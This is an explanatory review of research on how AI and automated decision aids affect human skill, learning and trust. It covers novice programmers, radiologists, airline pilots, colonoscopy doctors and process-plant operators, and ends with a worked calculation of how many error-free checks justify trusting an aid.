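Novices may also misjudge how much of the work they do themselves. Seven of the 12 had rated themselves as more involved in AI-assisted work than the researchers observed them to be, and none had rated themselves as less involved. They were rating their usual work, though, and the researchers observed them on an unfamiliar task, which may explain part of the gap.

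### Finishing the task and understanding it

Ma and colleagues scored the completeness and validity of each participant's work, and separately asked participants to explain what the dataset lacked, how they had built the substitute, and what information the model used. The seven people who understood their work best had completed an average of 30% of the task, compared with 76% for the 11 who understood less. People who kept more control tended to understand the result better (rank correlation 0.73) but finish less of the task (−0.59).

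Experts averaged 51% on understanding and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts, all of whom had been very hands-off, scored zero. One of the three gave the work to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing their output. The expert scores vary so widely that the average gap between the groups could be anywhere from slightly below zero to more than 60 percentage points.

Expertise did little to protect people who didn't look for the hidden flaw, label leakage. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 submitted one with leakage, and none of them noticed. These 11 included seven of the nine novices and four of the six experts. Only two participants noticed or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were expert data scientists.

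Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their results, but their results were no better. A novice who has no other way to judge the work may therefore take their confidence as evidence that the work is good, when it mostly reflects their trust in AI.

The time limit may explain much of the trade-off between completion and understanding. Someone who explores the data for 20 minutes has only ten left to build, but over several days the same person might both understand the problem and finish the task. The scoring may also have contributed. Questions about stages a participant hadn't reached did not count, so people who built little had fewer chances to give a wrong answer. The researchers call their findings hypothesis-generating, which is appropriate since they studied 20 people at one company doing one task with one agent. They also measured understanding immediately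 after the task, so the study can't show what anyone learned for the next one.

### An experiment on learning to program

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested learning more directly. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. The participants were novices at this skill but not at programming, and over half had at least seven years' experience.

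The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks and was told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to explain concepts, read code and find errors in it.

The AI group learned less, scoring 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. They weren't clearly faster on average, partly because some of them spent several minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all 26 completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second.

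The largest gap was in finding errors. The group without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this practice explains the gap. This gap matters especially for supervision, because a person who checks an AI's code needs to find errors more than to remember how to write each line.

The average combines people who used the assistant in very different ways. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns of use.

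| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
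| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33% on the quiz. The 12 in the last three rows, who used the assistant to understand the library, averaged about 69%. They learned about as much as the group without AI, which averaged roughly two-thirds.

The patterns don't prove that asking for explanations causes learning, because people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more capable or more interested. The row with the highest score also contains only two people. But the four people in the third row spent the most time and learned the least, apparently because they had the assistant solve each problem rather than explain it, which suggests that frequent interaction is not enough for learning.

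The chat assistant in this experiment helped only when asked. An agent that edits the code directly requires even less thought from its user. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game with either such an agent or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students with the agent finished faster and produced more accurate code, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Among the agent users, weaker students produced code as accurate as stronger students did but understood it less well.

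The gap appeared in three of the four types of question, but not in the type that asked how the website would behave if someone changed a piece of the code. Those questions arguably come closest to testing whether a student has a working model of the program, while some of the others tested whether the student remembered what the code contained. The study is therefore evidence that agent users knew less about their code, and weaker evidence that they couldn't reason about it.

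Balepur and colleagues then asked the students to add features without the agent. Those who had used the agent earlier did slightly better, because they started with more complete programs. But when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, these students did worse than the others.

### Why the people who gain most are least able to check

A decision aid can improve a novice's work more than an expert's simply because the novice's unaided work is worse. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) mentions a call centre where an AI assistant raised productivity most among new and less skilled staff. But novices also have trouble judging whether an answer is right, and each time they accept one, they lose a chance to practise.

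In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how experience affects how well people judge advice. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

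| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced readers were nearly as accurate as the very experienced ones when the suggestions were correct, but less than half as accurate when the suggestions were wrong. If one suggestion in 100 were wrong and the readers behaved the same way, the inexperienced readers would score about 79% overall and the very experienced readers about 82%. A supervisor who looked only at those scores would have little idea how differently the two groups handled wrong suggestions.

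Readers saw a suggestion with every image, so the experiment can't show how well they would have rated the 12 misleading cases alone. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the errors were also far more frequent than in real systems, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The results are good evidence that readers at every level can follow wrong advice, but the percentages don't apply directly to a hospital.

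More recent work supports part of the finding about experience. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers responded when an AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such readings as unremarkable without AI but only seven with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group had only three readers, so one unusually cautious or trusting person could have a large effect.

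Experience may help less when the aid misses something than when it marks something falsely, because a false mark gives an expert something to dispute. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

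Telling people about AI's weaknesses doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians completed 20 hours of training on AI before working through written cases. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received its unaltered suggestions. Because every participant had been trained, the trial can't show whether the training helped.

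Good assistance can still be very valuable. In a Swedish screening trial of nearly 106,000 women, also in Sánchez's review, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. This result shows how well the screening programme worked, but not what a trainee in it learns.

Van Paassen and colleagues review a similar case among operators, an air traffic control experiment with a display that showed which speeds and headings would keep an aircraft clear of surrounding traffic. Novices, intermediates and experts all performed better with it. The experts mostly formed their own solution first and then used the display to confirm it. The less experienced participants let the display guide them, although it did not show which of the possible solutions a careful controller would prefer. They sometimes chose solutions with smaller safety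 margins that the experts would not have considered.

Trainees take longer to get enough practice when they work through fewer cases themselves. Ma and colleagues cite research in which people needed about seven opportunities to master one component of a skill. If a fault occurs ten times a year, a trainee who works through every case gets seven opportunities in about eight months. Accepting the computer's answer in four cases out of five extends this to three and a half years.

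### When to give a learner the answer

The case for early assistance is that a beginner may not know enough to make a useful first assessment. Someone who has never seen the solvent tank can't make an informed guess about the sensor, and may learn very little from guessing. A worked explanation can show which readings an experienced operator compares and why the surplus inflow must agree with the rise in level. Assistance can also make first practice safer, since an aid or an instructor can stop a trainee from running the pump dry. Some difficulties also take effort without helping trainees learn the task. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, people without AI got stuck on Python syntax unrelated to the library they were meant to learn, so the researchers added syntax hints to the main study.

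People can also gain some lasting skill from assisted work. Yao reports that when the call centre's AI failed temporarily, staff who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced. They may have learned from its suggestions, but they had also gained ordinary job experience in the meantime.

The case for withholding the aid's answer is that learners who first commit to their own find out what they got wrong. A trainee who writes down "faulty sensor, true level 2 metres" before seeing the aid's diagnosis has to explain any difference. One who sees the diagnosis first may find it obvious and believe they would have reached it alone. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) describes this overconfidence among struggling programming students, who often finish AI-assisted work believing they did better than they did. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment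 judged their learning more accurately, since those with AI reported learning less than those without it.

The best evidence that the form of help matters is a high school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, summarised by Yao. Students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got 48% higher grades on practice problems but 17% lower in a later exam without AI. An AI tutor that gave hints also improved practice grades, without lowering exam grades. These results support withholding complete answers, but they don't show that students must commit to an answer before receiving any help. None of these experiments varied only the timing of help.

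The same help may also affect some novices differently from others. Yao describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers in which junior lawyers who had used AI later worked without it. On average, they did no better than a comparison group, but more of them did very well and more did badly. The researchers interpret this to mean that the AI sped up learning for some and replaced it for others.

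Yao's own study found a related split among 10,419 people who practised on a programming website. After ChatGPT's release, those whose practice looked more AI-assisted, with more problems solved on the first attempt and fewer quick corrections, generally improved slightly less. This difference wasn't clear among people who had qualified for competitions that prohibit AI. The study didn't observe who used AI, and solving a problem on the first attempt may simply reflect skill, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments.

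Asking learners to commit to an answer before they see the aid's also has a drawback, because they may become attached to a wrong one. When a good aid disagrees with a beginner, the aid is usually right, so a trainee who defends their first answer on a live plant will usually be wrong.

This is a good reason to separate the trainee's diagnosis from the action taken. On a live plant, the trainee can write down a diagnosis while a qualified operator decides what to do, and the two can discuss any difference once the situation is safe. In a simulator, the trainee can act on the diagnosis and see the pump run dry without damaging anything.

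It therefore makes sense for instructors to begin with a few worked cases, then ask the trainee to identify the fault and predict what will happen before showing the computer's answer. Someone should check the worked cases beforehand, since a beginner can't be expected to notice an error in the explanation. If the trainee gets stuck, a hint about which meter to read leaves them more to work out than giving them the diagnosis would. The instructor can then vary the fault behind the same alarm so the trainee can't succeed by remembering the last answer.

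A trainee who has handled seven cases of excess inflow correctly may still be unable to recognise a faulty sensor. A trainer can test this by presenting a high-level alarm with a normal inflow reading and a recommendation to close the valve, then seeing whether the trainee asks for the sight glass reading.

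## How experienced operators keep the ability to assess a situation themselves

An operator who asks for the sight glass reading in a training exercise may not think to ask for it ten years later. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives what is still the standard explanation. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the rest, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Something is usually wrong with the process by the time the operator takes over, so the operator needs more skill than in routine operation, but gets little practice because the automatic system now does the routine work.

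Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because they rarely need anyone to step in.

The solvent tank has 250 high-level alarms a year, and a sensor fault causes one in 1,000 of them, so an operator sees a faulty sensor about once in four years, with or without a decision aid. The aid changes how much practice the operator gets from all the other alarms. Comparing the flow meters with the rising level exposes a faulty sensor. An operator who checks the meters at every alarm makes this comparison 250 times a year, while one who accepts each recommendation may not have made it for years.

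### What fades, and how fast

Bainbridge distinguished between manual skill, knowledge of how the process works, and a continually updated understanding of its state. An operator needs all three to take over, but loses and regains each in a different way.

Experienced operators can manually move a process to a new level smoothly, with very few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and correct. According to Bainbridge, operators who do not practise this skill mainly lose their sense of how far to move a control and when. They then have to wait to see the effect of each adjustment, and if the level swings, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the adjustment was wrong.

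The less operators use their knowledge of the process, the harder it becomes to recall, like a subject studied for a school exam and never thought about again. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace using that knowledge, because people remember little of what they have never applied.

The running picture consists of the operator's conclusions and predictions about the process, such as "the level is steady, and the pump can run until the next delivery". Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. Training can't provide it in advance because it describes the plant's current state. Even a highly skilled operator who hasn't been following the process doesn't have it. The solvent tank could overflow 10 minutes after the alarm, before that operator has had time to build it.

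### Airline pilots without their automation

Research on pilots supports the distinction, although it suggests manual skill lasts better than Bainbridge feared. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

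Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how this affects pilots' skills. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but didn't point out problems or suggest solutions.

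Without the autopilot or the flight director, which shows what control movements to make, the pilots followed their routes fairly well. On the arrival, they strayed significantly from their course in one of 48 assignments, from their speed in seven and from their altitude in five. With the automation on, the figures were zero, four and one. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying without the automation.

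The pilots did much worse without the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and moves it on to each new leg of the route. They had to navigate by radio beacons instead, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. Only one pilot finished without a significant error. Seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

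Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the beacon and fly to it, so forgetting how to use the equipment doesn't explain these errors. The more serious ones occurred when pilots failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. In Bainbridge's terms, they had kept much of their knowledge but had trouble maintaining a current picture of the situation. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science.

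The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and disabled the warnings that would normally have announced them.

| Hidden fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | What happened to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
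| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered a stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each fault, so they had little trouble with the first steps of the decision ladder. They had more trouble diagnosing the faults and responding safely in time. All five pilots who didn't check another altimeter left their altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who checked one. During the airspeed fault, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

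The experiment is weaker evidence that these abilities had faded, because Casner and colleagues didn't test the pilots before they began using automation or compare them with pilots who still navigated by hand. The pilots reported thorough early training in navigation, so forgetting is a likely explanation, but some may never have been good at handling puzzling instrument readings.

The researchers suspected that following along mentally while the computer flies helps to preserve these skills. They asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots were thinking about other things 20% of the time with the navigation computer and 5% without it, and those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). With 16 pilots, the true correlation could be from about 0.1 to 0.8. A wandering mind could also cause errors at the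 time without any long-term loss of skill.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Unlike the study of pilots, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) includes a "before" measurement. It covers doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the screen. The AI was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the system.

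The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

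The detection rate fell after the clinics introduced AI, but the study does not show that AI caused the fall. It had no comparison clinics without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had less time for each examination. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

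The results on the days with AI also make the cause less certain. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If the patients and the doctors' own searching had stayed the same, AI should have raised the detection rate to about 36%, but the rate was 25.3%. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors searched less carefully even when the AI was on.

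Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection rates fell most at the clinics where they started highest. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%.

If AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably became less attentive rather than forgetting what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated and focused without it. To rule out other changes over time, they also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months. That argument also counts against a rapid loss of skill from using AI. Inattention may be easier to reverse than lost knowledge, though the study didn't follow the doctors long enough to find out.

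Other researchers are more optimistic about the long-term effect. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues as "a reassuring signal". Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with AI for one period and without it for another, in random order. Such trials would separate the effect of AI from changes in the patients or the clinic much better than comparing two seasons can.

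### Meeting the aid's failures in training

Because a good aid makes few mistakes, researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether staging mistakes in training would help people catch them. They used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system that runs by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor fails. An aid then raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair. People can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but they have to click on each one to see it. This let the researchers record how much of the necessary evidence each person opened before accepting the diagnosis.

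In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people used this kind of aid. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only warned that it could fail. In the test that followed, those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. After a period of working properly, the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants followed it, and that these people had generally checked less all along. That is only five people, too few to show whether the training prevented participants from following a wrong diagnosis.

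The same group then used missed alarms in training instead of wrong diagnoses. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) taught 24 engineering students to find and manage faults by hand. In a second session, the students practised with the diagnostic aid on ten faults. The aid missed two of the faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest. Both groups were told that it could fail and that they should check it. All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid handled 11 faults correctly, missed two and finally misdiagnosed one.

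| Behaviour in the test | Warned only | Also met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

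Experiencing missed alarms made students much better at noticing the next one, but no better at questioning a diagnosis. In the group's work with wrong diagnoses, people who had experienced them checked diagnoses more carefully but didn't look at the system any more often while the aid reported no fault.

Trainers therefore need to stage each kind of failure. Operators who have practised with a level sensor whose reading drifts up to 3.5 metres may learn to question the alarm, but they won't necessarily look at the tank when the reading sticks at 2 metres and no alarm sounds.

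The warned students caught up with the trained students after a single missed alarm during the test. They apparently learned as much from that one real failure as the others had learned from training, but in a plant the first failure could cause an accident.

A larger experiment showed more clearly that seeing an early wrong diagnosis makes people less likely to follow a later one. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) gave half of 88 engineering students a wrong diagnosis at the start of their session. At the end, two of these 44 students followed another wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had seen only correct ones. Among the students who worked for two hours, those who had seen an early wrong diagnosis opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, while the others opened 92.0%. This difference lasted for the whole session.

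However, operators can open a reading without using it. Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. In another experiment, by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary evidence. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas those who caught the mistake slowed down. Of 14 people who diagnosed the same fault without an aid, 13 got it right. An instructor who checks only whether trainees open the right displays could therefore pass someone who isn't thinking about what the displays show. Asking trainees to explain why the readings fit the diagnosis would be a better test.

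The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training can't prevent it. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means eliminate, since some people still followed wrong advice after experiencing a failure. But a drop from nine errors to two would be valuable if it also occurred in control rooms. The participants were students who had learned the task only days before, so these experiments show how training changes checking but provide very little evidence about how to preserve a skill over a career.

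Manzey and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of the effects over a few hours. After two hours with a diagnostic aid, the students diagnosed faults by hand as accurately as before, and faster. The group whose aid had also carried out the repairs became slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level within its limits, while the groups that had carried out the repairs themselves improved.

### Ways to keep in practice

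Operators can keep in practice by regularly working without the aid. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift. This exercises manual skill and knowledge, and makes the operator keep track of what the real plant is doing. But performance is worse while the aid is off. If AI raises the detection rate in colonoscopy by 8 points and a clinic turns it off for one patient in ten, then in about eight of every 1,000 patients, doctors will miss an adenoma they would have found with the AI on. On a plant where mistakes are hard to undo, it is safer to hide only the aid's diagnosis until the operator has made one, and leave the alarms and automatic shutdown on.

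Working without the aid may not be enough to preserve this ability, though. The Polish doctors performed nearly half of their later examinations without AI, and their detection rate still fell, although AI may not have been the cause.

The value of manual practice also depends on which aids the operator turns off. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots sometimes flew without the autopilot to stay in practice, but they left the flight director on and so mostly followed its instructions. Casner and colleagues thought this probably wasn't enough to keep the pilots' instrument scanning sharp. Similarly, a tank operator who closes the valve by hand on the aid's recommendation practises the movement but not the diagnosis.

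Simulator sessions let operators practise handling faults that are too rare or dangerous to practise on the plant. One session every three months, with one sensor fault in each, would give the tank operator four a year, 16 times as many as ordinary work provides. The plant has to pay for the simulator, an instructor and staff to cover the shift. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that only training in fast, precise reactions requires a realistic one. Practising for a fault that shows in how readings change over time, such as a slow drift, requires a simulator that runs in real time.

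No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies for solving problems rather than responses to particular faults. Repeating a few familiar failures may do little to teach such strategies. Seven of Casner's pilots said they at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they handled the three hidden faults no better than the other pilots. Besides varying the faults, an instructor can include sessions where the aid is right, so that operators don't learn to reject its advice automatically.

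Rehearsing diagnoses is the easiest option. In a quiet fifteen minutes, a crew can take an old alarm, cover up the outcome, and work out how each possible cause would affect the other readings. Bainbridge cites research in which simple pictures of a control panel were adequate for training people to find some types of fault. Rehearsal keeps crews using their knowledge of the process, but it doesn't maintain manual skill, and a case on paper gives no practice at noticing that something is wrong. Crews can get some of that practice on the live plant, for example by predicting the inflow meter's reading before looking at it, which also updates their mental picture of the plant's current state.

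Telling operators to watch more closely is unlikely to work. Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Plants have tried to enforce attention by requiring operators to log readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Nobody has established how often operators need any of this practice. In the Berlin experiment, the benefit of meeting a wrong diagnosis lasted at least two hours, the longest the researchers measured. Mengelkoch's pilots had lost cognitive skills after four months without flying, and may have begun losing them much sooner. Newer methods prompt people to reason for themselves before accepting an AI's answer. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, De Jong (2026) notes that researchers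 have mostly tested these methods within single sessions, and warns that people may get used to the prompts and answer them without thinking, or come to depend on them and reflect only when prompted.

A plant can find a reasonable interval between sessions for its own staff by giving different crews an unannounced simulated fault one, three and six months after their last session. If most crews still find a faulty sensor after three months but not after six, sessions need to be closer to three months apart. The test should use a fault that wasn't in the last session.

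## How checking a computer's advice builds trust, and when checking can be reduced

An operator who diagnoses an alarm before looking at the aid's answer gets some practice and finds out whether the aid's answer matches. When an aid is new, this comparison may matter more than the practice, because nobody in the control room knows how far to rely on the aid. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the aid is in the kind of case at hand. Without evidence of that reliability, operators can have calibrated trust only by luck.

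### Why a new aid calls for parallel work

A good outcome doesn't show that a new aid's advice was right. If an operator briefly closes the inflow valve on a solvent tank on the aid's advice, nothing goes wrong whether the tank was overfilling or the level sensor had failed. The advice is also plausible in both cases, so a plausibility check doesn't show whether it was right.

To check the aid's advice, an operator needs a conclusion that could have differed from it, such as one reached from the flow meters and the maintenance log before seeing the aid's answer. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, and someone can read the sight glass to find out which. If they agree, the operator has more reason to trust the aid, but only to the extent that the operator would have noticed an error.

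A plant can collect many of these comparisons with little effort by running the aid in the background before anyone uses it. Operators handle alarms as usual, the computer stores the advice it would have given, and an engineer compares the two every week. The advice can't influence the operators because they don't see it. But an operator's usual shortcut may rely on the same level reading as the aid, so at least some of the comparisons need a full assessment.

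An operator's own assessment matters less when events will soon show whether the computer's advice was right. If the computer forecasts that a power line will carry 90% of its capacity at noon tomorrow, anyone can check the meter at noon. Recommendations can seldom be tested so clearly, because acting on them changes what happens next.

In 1985 Rasmussen described how two partners, such as a person and a computer, could share a decision. Both have to follow the problem, but only the partner responsible for the decision has to work it out completely. The other can rely on estimates, provided they are good enough for understanding and trusting the responsible partner's messages.

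With a decision aid, the operator is responsible and so has to assess the situation fully. If the computer had the authority to close the valve itself, the operator would only need an estimate. For example, the operator could glance at the flow meters to check whether the computer's diagnosis fits the rising level.

On this account, some checking remains necessary even when the computer has taken over the decision. If operators stay responsible but gradually stop assessing cases, there may be no one who assesses them fully.

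### How many clean checks are enough

Suppose the aid is wrong in a share *p* of cases, and operators independently check *n* recommendations. The chance that they find no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

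| Checks without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Time needed at 250 alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2 weeks |
| 30 | 9.5% | 6 weeks |
| 100 | 3% | 5 months |
| 598 | 0.5% | 2.4 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12 years |

After 100 checks that find no errors, operators know only that the aid's error rate is probably below about 3%. That limit is six times the 0.5% below which a full assessment of a tank alarm is no longer worthwhile. The actual rate may be far lower, but 100 checks are too few to establish that.

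At 40 euros each, 598 checks on a single tank would cost about 24,000 euros, more than the price of two ruined pumps. A company with 20 tanks could combine their records and reach 598 in about six weeks, as long as the tanks really are similar.

The calculation assumes that each check catches any error present. If a full assessment catches only 80% of errors, operators need 748 clean checks to get below 0.5%. If they look only at the inflow meter, which catches 60%, they need 998. Repeating a check that can't catch any errors provides no evidence.

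Relying on a system's past record also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. A software update, a different type of sensor or a new product in the tank can all make the old record less relevant. The past cases should be separate events, because operators learn little more from twenty alarms caused by one disturbance than from a single alarm.

If the operators find one error, they need about 950 checks in total, instead of 598, to get below 0.5%. If the manufacturer corrects the fault, strictly speaking the count starts again, because the aid has changed.

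### What a clean record leaves untested

Even 598 checks without an error provide very little evidence about novel cases. If one case in 50 is novel, only about 12 of those checks involved one. With no errors in 12 cases, the upper bound on the aid's error rate for novel cases is 22%.

The record may not contain the dangerous case. If the level sensor is at fault in one alarm in 1,000, there is a 55% chance that none of the 598 alarms involved a faulty sensor. The aid could then have a perfect record and still be wrong every time the sensor fails.

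Staging a known but rare fault makes much more sense than waiting for it to occur. An engineer can feed the aid a false level reading together with normal flow readings and see within minutes what it recommends. An aid that receives only the level reading is bound to fail this test, so there is no need to run it.

Keeping separate counts for different kinds of case helps operators see where they still have reason to check. "No errors in 586 routine alarms and none in 12 unusual ones" is much more informative than "no errors in 598", because it shows that few unusual alarms have been checked.

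### How trust responds to faults

People don't calculate upper bounds as they work, so researchers have studied how trust changes in practice. *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could leave part of the work to automation or do it by hand. Participants rated their trust in the automation, and the researchers compared these ratings with how much participants used and monitored it.

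Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component but not to independent components. People used the automation when they trusted it and took over when they didn't. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it.

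This can keep operators' trust at the wrong level. Operators who trust an aid too much stop making the checks that would expose its errors, while those who distrust it and work by hand may never find out that it has become reliable.

In a related experiment published in 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray tracked people's trust in automation over repeated runs of a simulated pasteurisation plant, introducing faults along the way. In their statistical model of the trust ratings, trust depended on the plant's recent performance, whether a fault had occurred, and how much the person had previously trusted the automation. After a fault, trust recovered over several runs. The choice between automatic and manual control also depended on people's confidence in their own ability, so an operator with little self-confidence may use an aid without trusting it much.

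Suppose an operator's trust is 8 out of 10, falls to 4 after a fault, and then regains 40% of the remaining loss with each clean run. After four clean runs, trust is back to about 7.5, but four runs are far too few to show that the fault is gone, unless somebody has found and fixed its cause.

These early findings are less secure than their influence suggests. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a database of replication studies, lists one attempt to repeat Muir and Moray's work, by a different Lee and colleagues in 2021. It records the attempt as failed because the patterns in the new data didn't match the original ones. This is a good reason not to predict a particular crew's behaviour from the 1996 results, though one failed replication doesn't prove them wrong.

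### What aviators said and what they did

How much operators say they trust an aid may not predict what they do. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested this with 17 US Army aviators averaging nearly 2,200 flying hours. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, handling four simulated tasks at once. They could turn on automation for any task at any time, and the computer prompted them to do so when their performance slipped.

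The aviators answered questions about their trust in automation generally beforehand, and about their trust in this automation after each trial. Those who trusted automation more in general also reported more trust after the trials. But neither measure predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they turned it on themselves or whether they followed the prompts.

The type of task made a much bigger difference. Over the 68 trials, the aviators chose to automate resource management 59 times and target tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they felt busier.

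With only 17 people in the study, a simple correlation between trust and use would have to be nearly 0.5 to reach statistical significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. This makes it weak evidence that trust has no effect, though it is still good evidence that a questionnaire can't replace watching what people do.

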